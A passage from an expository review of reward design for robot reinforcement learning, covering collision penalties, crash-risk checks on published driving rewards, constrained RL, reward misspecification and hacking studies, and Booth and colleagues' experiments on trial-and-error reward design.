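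Letting runs continue after a collision can also speed up learning. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) allowed navigating robots several collisions before restarting the environment, so they could retry difficult arrangements of obstacles. The robots reached target success rates with less experience, and small collision allowances gave the most consistent gains.

The drawback is that a robot may come to rely on surviving collisions. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested the same controllers under both rules without retraining them. One set explored 20.38 sectors on average when robots could recover from collisions, but only 11.48 when a collision ended the run. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because even a careful robot explores less in a shorter run. The paper nevertheless concludes that these controllers had learned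 a high-risk strategy that depended on the tolerance for minor collisions.

### Crash risk in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined the effects of such constants in real reward functions. In the 2023 journal version of their review, they apply eight sanity checks to the 19 driving papers. They studied 10 of these papers closely, usually after corresponding with the researchers who wrote them. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

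| Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 included shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee that it was safe |
| 2. Ranking runs differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Accepting too much risk | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would have |
| 4. A loophole that the robot can learn | No catastrophic cases; one reward kept a racing car in the centre of the track |
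| 5. Missing outcomes | All 10 omitted at least one |
| 6. Counting an outcome twice | No count; an example is penalizing both collisions and repair costs |
| 7. Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their design process did this |
| 8. Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that such a penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Only two of the eight papers acknowledged using shaping, and none separated it from the true reward. Potential-based shaping would have required that separation.

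For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. They assumed people would prefer the parked car. Nine of the 10 papers gave enough information to estimate the returns, which Knox and colleagues calculated without discounting.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
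| Crowds (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City benchmark (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving with route commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

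(The study prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its own formula and later results imply about −2,342.)

Under seven of the nine rewards, driving to a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. The exceptions are the rewards for crowds and the intersection. In most of the seven, the rewards for speed or progress are much larger than the crash penalty. The CARLA reward, for example, gives 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck, plus 2 for leaving the lane. Arriving still returns about twice as much as crashing halfway, or more, so the rewards don't encourage a car to crash when it could arrive.

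The third check measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Knox and colleagues look for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For the intersection reward, this gives p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83. Driving is worthwhile if at least 83% of trips succeed, which allows about one crash for every five successful trips. To convert this to distance, Knox and colleagues count each success as a full route and each crash as half a route. The intersection route is about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is one collision per 0.11 kilometres. For LeTS-Drive it is one per 1.02 kilometres.

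Even at the LeTS-Drive figure, the car would crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 in the United States. The comparison is rough because it relies on police-reported collisions and an estimate of how much alcohol raises the risk, but the gap is so large that better estimates probably wouldn't change the conclusion for the road-driving rewards. That conclusion doesn't extend to the racing game, which shouldn't have to meet a road-safety standard.

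The accepted risk also depends on the time limit. The parked car at the intersection loses 0.01 in each of the 100 steps of its 20-second run, for a return of −1. The same paper used a 60-second limit when the car's view was blocked. With that limit on the same route, parking would return −3, and the break-even success rate would fall from 83% to 65%. The car could crash every 47 metres and still score better than if it stayed parked. Tripling the time limit to give the car longer to find a safe gap would therefore make riskier driving worthwhile.

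### Penalties that stop a robot from trying

The obvious remedy is to raise the crash penalty. If waiting is worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth G, a crash probability of q is just acceptable when the penalty is G(1 − q)/q. With a goal worth 10 and an acceptable risk of one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would be 99,990.

A robot that has just begun learning might crash in half its attempts, so each attempt would return about −50,000 on average. It would quickly learn to stand still, and then get no practice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may correctly conclude that its current policy is too dangerous and get stuck there. They suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small crash penalty that is gradually raised to its true value.

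Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, tested the effect of an inflated penalty on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to press a button set in a box, using any part of its body. The normal reward function encouraged pushing the button down and included a smaller penalty for hitting the rest of the box. The researchers trained sets of five policies with Domino, an existing method that looks for different ways to do the same task. When they greatly increased the collision penalty, the policies avoided the button entirely, and their returns were near zero.

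The researchers also tried a method that searches for complete movements that press the button, then uses them to start training. The inflated penalty lowered its returns too, but they remained much higher than Domino's, and all its policies pressed the button. Braun and colleagues describe the inflated reward as misspecified, but pressing the button still earned more than avoiding it, so the robots that stayed away had failed to find the better policy. An even larger penalty could make staying away the best policy if pressing the button carried any risk of a collision.

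Results from navigation are less dramatic. Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that collision penalties often make robots too cautious. They trained robots to find objects in simulated rooms using a camera. A penalty of 0.1 per collision raised the share of runs that reached the target without a collision only from 60.0% to 61.2%, well within the variation between trials. The share rose to 65.3% when they trained without a penalty for the first million episodes, then added a penalty of 0.5 and a module that predicted collisions. This is consistent with the advice to introduce penalties late, but the predictor may account for some or all of the gain.

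A small penalty worked better in *The One RING* (2024), which trained one navigation policy for robots with many different bodies. Adding a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of collision-free runs from 46.90% to 60.57%.

A large collision penalty doesn't always stop a robot from trying to reach its goal. In the experiment with the two pillars, the arm reached the goal safely in 92.5% of runs with a penalty of 0.2 and in 90.2% with a penalty of 10. The arm could learn a way around the pillars because their average positions never changed. By contrast, an arm that has to press a button inside a box can't keep well away from the box.

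The larger penalty also did little to keep the arm at a safe distance. Its average clearance rose from 9.6 to 17.3 millimetres, but only 2 of the 10 trained policies still succeeded in at least half their runs with the thickest pillars. A collision penalty applies only on contact, so it doesn't penalize a near miss any more than a wide detour. With a penalty for being near the pillars, the average clearance was 47.9 millimetres, and all 30 policies passed the same test.

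### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a designer set a limit of one crash in 100 trips without deciding how many arrivals a crash is worth. The robot maximises its expected return, J_R, while keeping its expected total cost, J_C, no higher than a limit d. If each crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, J_C is the probability of a crash.

The usual method combines the two in a formula called a Lagrangian:

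L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The number λ, called a multiplier, is a crash penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, the robot can use an ordinary learning method with the reward R − λC, where R is the reward and C the cost at each step. The algorithm also updates the multiplier. *PPO-EAL* (2026), which applies the method to robot control, gives the basic rule:

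λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot stays below it, but never becomes negative.

In the example where the robot stood still, an attempt earned 10 with probability 0.9 and crashed with probability 0.1. Suppose the designer removes the fixed penalty of 100 and sets a crash limit of 0.01. With λ starting at 0 and α = 100, the training would go as follows:

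1. An attempt is worth 9, so the robot tries. Its crash rate is 0.09 above the limit, and λ rises by 9 at each update.
2. After 11 updates, λ is 99. An attempt is now worth 9 − 0.1 × 99 = −0.9, so the robot waits.
3. While the robot waits, its crash rate is 0.01 below the limit, and λ falls by 1 at each update. When λ drops below 90, the robot tries again.

From then on, the robot makes attempts in about one update period out of ten, and its average crash rate is 1%. The multiplier hovers around 90, the penalty at which attempting and waiting are equally good. The algorithm has found this penalty by itself, but the robot exceeded the limit throughout the first 11 updates, which would be a serious problem on a real road.

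*PPO-EAL* reduces these swings by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the multiplier's overshoots above a certain level shrink towards zero as training continues.

Other robot studies adapt the cost to the task. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two four-legged robots carry a shared load and gives each robot its own cost limit and multiplier. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) limits how much a robot intrudes into the areas where people might walk next. Intrusions are much more common than collisions, so they give the robot more to learn from.

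Braun and colleagues provide some evidence that a limit can replace a hand-tuned weight, although their limit concerned task performance rather than safety. Their method made policies as different as possible while requiring each to earn a set share of the best known return. Across four simulated robot tasks, it produced 1.5 times as much variety as the strongest competing method, with similar task performance. In the search stage, multipliers performed no worse overall than a hand-tuned weight and gave higher returns on the button task. With a limit, a designer can require 75% of the best return without knowing what weight would achieve it.

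The main weakness of the standard method is that the limit holds only on average. In the worked example, the best policy that meets the limit is to attempt one trip in ten, chosen at random. Every attempt still has a 10% chance of a crash, and the robot meets the limit because it usually stays at home. A delivery robot could offset a dangerous crossing with many trips along empty pavements. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but in a constrained MDP the optimal policies may all be random.

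Limits on failure have the same weakness. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) trained comparison policies, including one for an underwater vehicle, under the constraint that they reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. A policy that meets this constraint can still fail in one run out of 20, and those failures may all come from the same difficult starting positions.

A designer can make the limit stricter by applying it to the worst runs. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) adjusts the multiplier using conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs. If that fraction were 5%, a robot could no longer offset a few very dangerous runs with many safe ones, though less dangerous runs within the worst 5% could still offset more dangerous ones.

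Another approach is to set a limit for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is fundamentally unsuited to this because it weights danger equally in every state. The paper uses a neural network to assign different multipliers to different states, so the penalty can be high at a dangerous crossing and low on an empty pavement.

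## Reward functions with wrong weights or missing terms

A hand-written reward usually adds together several features of the robot's state or movement, each with its own weight:

R = w₁ × progress + w₂ × clearance + w₃ × speed + w₄ × smoothness

The return is then the same weighted sum applied to each feature's total over the run. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only their ratios matter. The ratio of two weights sets, for example, how many seconds of delay the robot will accept to avoid one second close to a person. A feature that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so the robot will give up any amount of it for a slight gain in something else. Designers left out features in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied.

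Suppose a delivery robot can take a direct route of 20 seconds, 5 of them close to people, or a wide route of 26 seconds that avoids people. The designer would accept 3 seconds of delay to avoid 1 second close to people. The true reward is therefore −1 per second, plus a further −3 for each second close to people. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Penalty per second close to people | Direct route | Wide route | Best policy |
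|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (term missing) | −20 | −26 | Direct |
| 1 | −25 | −26 | Direct |
| 2 | −30 | −26 | Wide |
| 3 (true objective) | −35 | −26 | Wide |

Any penalty above 1.2 produces the right choice in this layout, so a designer who wrote 2 instead of 3 would not notice the mistake. In a layout where the wide route took 32 seconds, however, a penalty of 2 would send the robot past the people (−30 against −32), while the true reward would still favour the wide route (−32 against −35).

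### Faulty rewards in traffic control

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how such errors affect policies as the learner gets better at optimising. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, the largest with at least 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. They scored the policies under both the proxy and the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden.

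In the traffic task, the policy controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. Three of the four traffic proxies failed:

| Fault in the proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
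| Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

A misweighted proxy reward includes the right features but gives them the wrong relative weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different feature in place of the one that matters. A proxy with a scope error measures a feature over too small an area or too short a time.

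The proxy based on average speed failed on a highway that autonomous cars join from an on-ramp. Policies with small networks merged the cars, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to make room. Average speed rose, but the average commute time also rose because passengers on the ramp were stuck.

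Average speed can rise even as the average commute gets longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 1.2 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 24 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp for 10 minutes, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. Staying on the ramp raises the average speed from 24 to 28.6 metres per second, but it also raises the average commute from 50 seconds to at least 67.

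The small networks behaved better only because they optimised the proxy less well. A designer who developed the reward with a small network would have seen orderly merging and had no reason to suspect a fault. The larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward, which is much stronger evidence of misspecification than bad behaviour alone. Letting the cars choose their acceleration more precisely had a similar effect to using a larger network, in that the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

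Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from proxies that were only weakly related to the true reward. They measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of a policy. The correlation was clearly positive in most cases, even for fully trained policies that hacked the reward. The exception was the on-ramp case, where it was negative.

Because the falls were sudden, extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted them. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. When the fault was a wrong weight, one detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 81% of the time on the merging road and 89% of the time at a bottleneck. For the policies trained on average speed, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Other detectors did better on those policies and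 worse elsewhere.

### When optimising a proxy can never hurt

A proxy reward is unhackable if optimising it can never lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues showed that almost no proxy is unhackable when every randomised policy is allowed. Their theorem also covers any smaller set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones.

The delivery robot shows why randomness matters. Add a third route that takes 40 seconds and avoids people, and compare the true penalty of 3 with a proxy penalty of 2:

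| Choice | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Wide route | −26 | −26 |
| Direct route | −35 | −30 |
| Long route | −40 | −40 |
| Coin toss between wide and long | −33 | −33 |

If the robot must pick one of the three routes, the proxy is unhackable, because both rewards rank the routes in the same order. If the robot can also toss a coin between the wide and long routes, the rankings conflict, because the coin toss ranks above the direct route under the true reward but below it under the proxy.

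The general argument rests on the fact that a policy's return is linear in its visit counts:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, and the sum covers all states and actions. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and the return under each reward function is linear in those coordinates. If two returns increase in different directions, some small step from any point raises one and lowers the other. Randomised policies make every such step available because the robot can change its action probabilities by any small amount. The conflict disappears only if both returns increase in the same direction or one return is the same for every policy.

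The theorem still applies if the robot considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain an open region.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies have different visit counts, some unhackable proxy neither scores all the policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This result covers the deterministic policies in a finite MDP, since there are finitely many of them. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie. The reward at that point can serve as the proxy because it scores those two policies equally but does not reverse the true reward's ranking of any pair.

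Their cleaning robot example shows how wrong the weights can be before a proxy becomes hackable on a finite set of policies. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. The proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single room under both rewards. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives the pair a higher reward.

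A hackable proxy can still be harmless. In the delivery example, the wide route is best under both rewards, so a robot that learned the best policy would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict.

### Sliding along walls in simulation

A missing penalty term may go unnoticed in a simulator where the outcome it should penalize doesn't hinder the robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found such a case in Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. By default, a robot in Habitat that drives into a wall slides along it, whereas a real robot's bump sensors make it stop.

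Simulated robots in Habitat learned to shorten their measured paths by sliding along obstacles. A robot touching an obstacle would command a forward move and slide around the corner. Habitat measured only the straight line between the start and end of the move, even if that line passed through the wall, so sliding counted as a shortcut. The robots' score was success weighted by path length (SPL), which is zero for failing and highest for reaching the goal by the shortest route. SPL includes no penalty for touching a wall.

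Kadian and colleagues measured how much sliding distorted simulated results. They scanned a laboratory room in three arrangements of obstacles, then ran nine trained policies a total of 405 times on a real robot and 405 times in a simulated copy of the room. With sliding enabled, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely.

| Agreement between simulation and reality | Sliding on | Sliding off |
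|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order by SPL (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

The policies and the real-world results were the same in both columns, and neither simulation included motor noise, so sliding accounts for the improvement.

The evidence that sliding ruined the policies themselves is weaker. Kadian and colleagues state that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but in their laboratory the three policies trained with sliding had a higher average SPL (0.61) than the six trained without it (0.55). The comparison is imperfect because the six had also trained with motor noise, and the room was only 6.5 by 10 metres. Tests in larger simulated buildings fit the claim better, since turning sliding off there cut the average SPL of the three policies from 0.61 to 0.34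 and that of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46.

The simulator's physics was wrong, so the change of environment is partly to blame, but a large enough penalty for touching walls would have made sliding a bad choice even in the simulator. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that sliding is still on by default in Habitat. Most of the published code it examined turns sliding off. The exception was FGPrompt, which navigates to the place shown in a photograph and left sliding on for both training and testing.

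### Terrain the designer never met

A designer can't assign a weight to something they didn't think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

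Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training environment. Let v be the weights the designer wrote, w the true weights, and f(v) the average feature totals that the robot would produce in the training environment by following v. The assumption becomes:

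P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·f(v))

The product w·f(v) is the true return of the behaviour that v produces. The number β sets how good the robot assumes the designer to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before the robot sees the reward. Z(w) sums the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written, so that weights don't become more probable just because they score all behaviour highly. Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so the researchers approximated it.

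The training environment has no lava, so the lava total in f(v) is zero whatever reward the designer wrote. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential term and Z(w). If the robot began with no assumption linking lava to the other terrains, the written reward doesn't change its beliefs about lava, and so gives it no reason to favor a lava weight of zero over a large penalty.

This uncertainty protects the robot only if it plans cautiously. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and each cell of dirt gives −0.1. A short route crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight cells of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −1, 0 and +1.

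| How the robot values lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| As written (0) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average of the three weights (0) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Worst of the three weights (−1) | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Averaging over the possible weights gives the same answer as taking the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible weights and choose the route with the best return under the worst of them. They found it more reliable to pick the worst weights separately at each step than once for the whole route, because the second method needs a single set of sampled weights to penalize every dangerous terrain.

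The tests of the method used simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a sensor reading for each terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often drove through it. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot using the method tended to choose targets on which both sensors agreed.

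In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell and no reading for lava. The method still worked well when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava cells as "target", and the robot lost the information that made them look unusual.

The robot's caution makes it avoid unfamiliar things even when they would be good, such as a pot of gold. The method also depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the robot's features. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would match the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer questions when the possible rewards conflict.

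### Designers who misjudge the robot

Inverse Reward Design assumes that the designer can roughly predict how the robot will behave in training. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider designers who are wrong about the robot or its surroundings. In their example, a robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused them. If the designer rewards pressing the switch they believe is safe, the robot ends up in the unsafe state. No reward both looks right to the designer and leads to the safe state, because reaching that state requires pressing the switch the designer believes is unsafe.

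They use the example to prove that a single correct reward may not exist when the designer's model of the task differs from the robot's. This is a serious objection to methods that search for one true reward, but the proof assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and the action taken there, and that the robot can't act in an end state. The designer can therefore reward only the pressing of a switch. If the designer could reward arrival in the safe state, the robot would press the correct switch, even though the designer expected it to press the other one. So rewarding outcomes is safer than rewarding the actions that supposedly lead to them. Even then, a designer who believes that a robot can't climb onto a table won't think to penalise it for doing so.

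Mechergui and Sreedharan propose recovering the designer's expectations instead of a true reward. An expectation sets a limit on how often the robot visits certain states, such as never for a staircase and more than never for the goal. Their method assumes that the robot knows the designer's mistaken model, and works as follows:

1. The robot finds the policies that are optimal for the written reward in the designer's model. States that none of them visits may be forbidden, and states that all of them visit may be goals.
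2. Using its own model, the robot looks for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal.
3. If no such policy exists, the robot asks the designer about the states that cause the conflict, then tries again.

The method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average across five kinds of grid task, though some grids had more than 100 cells. The slowest group of problems took an average of 225 seconds. If the designer's answers and the robot's copy of the designer's model are correct, any policy the method finds meets all the expectations.

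A modified version of Inverse Reward Design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the modified version left out the Bayesian calculation and the worst-case planning. The experiment also used simulated answers, and a robot would rarely have an accurate copy of its designer's misconceptions.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

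Asking people to compare the robot's runs requires no model of their beliefs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to correct a hand-written reward instead of learning a new one from nothing. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a correction g to the proxy:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

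A neural network computes g, which starts at zero. The method also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record k runs of that policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each of the k² pairs that contain one run of each policy.
4. Fit g again, using all the comparisons so far.

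The fitting step assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(G₂ − G₁)), where G₁ and G₂ are the runs' returns. Training adjusts g to make the recorded answers likely, subject to two penalties. One keeps g small on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The other keeps g small on the preferred run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. The method therefore tends to correct a wrong ranking by lowering the rejected run's reward and leaving the preferred run's reward unchanged. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

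In one example, the proxy scores routes 1 to 4 as 10, 3, 5 and 8, but route 1 is poor, route 3 is acceptable and route 4 is the best. The robot initially chooses route 1 because it has the highest score, while the reference policy takes route 3. A comparison of the two shows that route 3 is better, so the method lowers route 1's score below 5, and the robot switches to route 4, which now scores highest. Ordinary fitting might instead have raised route 3's score above 10, and the robot would then have copied the reference policy.

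The method can also stop too soon. If route 2 were the best, the robot would still switch to route 4. The next comparison would show that route 4 beats route 3, as the proxy already indicated, so the method would make no further correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers and comparisons that cover every possible run of both policies.

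The tests used the on-ramp traffic proxy from Pan and colleagues, pandemic and blood-glucose tasks, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. After two rounds, the method was well ahead of all rivals on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, it only matched a standard method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. Further runs confirmed that it never had a statistically significant lead over all rivals at once in traffic, although its results were more stable.

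A learned reward can also go wrong, as it did in the tomato grid. The robot should earn a reward only on its first visit to each tomato. After about 1,800 comparisons, the standard method had learned to reward every visit, and the robot stayed beside one tomato. This is the same fault as in the football robot that kept touching the ball.

The traffic and tomato tasks each used k = 19, which makes 361 comparisons per round. The glucose task used 1,521 and the pandemic task 6,241. At 30 seconds per comparison, two rounds for the traffic task would take one person about six hours. But each round involves only 38 different runs, so ranking them might give the same information with much less work.

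The researchers generated the answers in these tests from the true reward, with some random errors. They did not use people because they judged that paying experts for so many comparisons would cost too much. On the tomato grid, performance got worse when they doubled the noise setting, which would lower a 90% chance of a right answer to 75%. The method also failed there when they replaced the proxy with a random reward, so it needs a reward that is at least partly right. The quality of the reference policy mattered much less, and an untrained one worked about as well.

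Real people's errors might also be less random than the simulated ones. Someone comparing two recordings of the highway could easily prefer the one with fast-moving traffic and overlook the cars stuck on the ramp. If most people did this, their answers would reinforce the fault in the proxy.

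## How experts and language models write faulty rewards

Most designers develop rewards by trial and error. They write a reward function, train a policy with it, watch what the robot does, then revise the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. All the driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

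The designer stops adjusting the reward when the robot seems to behave as intended. By then, the reward may work only with one learning algorithm, or only in the few layouts the designer happened to watch.

### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues studied the loop on a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the simulated robot moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and only drinking at the water ends its thirst. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

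A reward on this grid consists of four numbers, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, neither]

The true objective is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Its best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns and walk back to the water. Because the robot must drink before it can eat, a designer may be tempted to also reward it for not being thirsty.

### Rewards that suit one learning setup

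To test whether a good reward works well for every learner, Booth and colleagues built thousands of rewards from nine possible values between −1 and 1. They excluded those that plainly favoured drinking over eating, leaving 5,196. They trained 10 robots on each reward with Q-learning, counted the steps without hunger over 2,000 training runs, and ranked the rewards by that count. They then ranked the rewards again after changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts an entry in the Q-table.

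The table compares the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Even at 0.12, two settings rank only about 56% of reward pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance.

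Some of the disagreement is noise, since each score is an average over only 10 robots. The discount factor can also change which policy is best, as it did for the bicycle and for the robot behind the wall. Those three comparisons therefore mix a change in the task with a change in learning. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, yet the correlation there is just as low.

Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], robots spent at most about 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, and at least 86,000 at γ = 0.8. Every run has the same length, so adding 1 to each number gives an equivalent reward, [0, 0, 0, 1.1], which is close to the true objective. The gap therefore probably comes from learning rather than from the reward itself. One possible reason is that Q-tables usually start at zero. With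 a reward of −1 at most steps, the correct entries can approach −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. The robot therefore has far more to correct at γ = 0.99, and until it does, every action it hasn't tried looks better than those it has.

A second experiment compared Q-learning with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms on 107 rewards. The correlations for the six pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], robots trained by one algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, while those trained by another averaged 107 steps. The gap narrowed in 30 further runs, to about 139,000 steps versus 15,000.

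Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it works well in the designer's setup but worse than some alternative across other setups. Overfitting can spoil comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and rival algorithms then learn less from it, the comparison may show only that the reward suits their own algorithm.

### Thirty people write a reward

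Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same grid. Each reward had to work wherever the food and water were. All the participants had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Eighteen were doctoral students or more senior, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten.

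To check the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy under each one, so that failures in learning would not be mistaken for faults in the reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 of the rewards (53%) failed in at least one layout. The positions changed each time a participant trained a new robot, but there were 12 layouts and participants tried only 4.1 different rewards on average, so many probably never saw their final reward tested with food and water in opposite corners.

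Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1] alone. Submitting the true objective unchanged would have given a correct reward.

The study also found overfitting. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, abandoned a reward that averaged 138,092 steps without hunger with one of these algorithms and submitted one that averaged 1,031. But a fairly small difference counted as overfitting. 20,000 steps out of a million was enough, and the researchers excluded the algorithm the participant had chosen, with which the final reward may have done better. The 53% figure is more reliable because it depends only on the reward and the discount factor.

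### Scoring states instead of summing rewards

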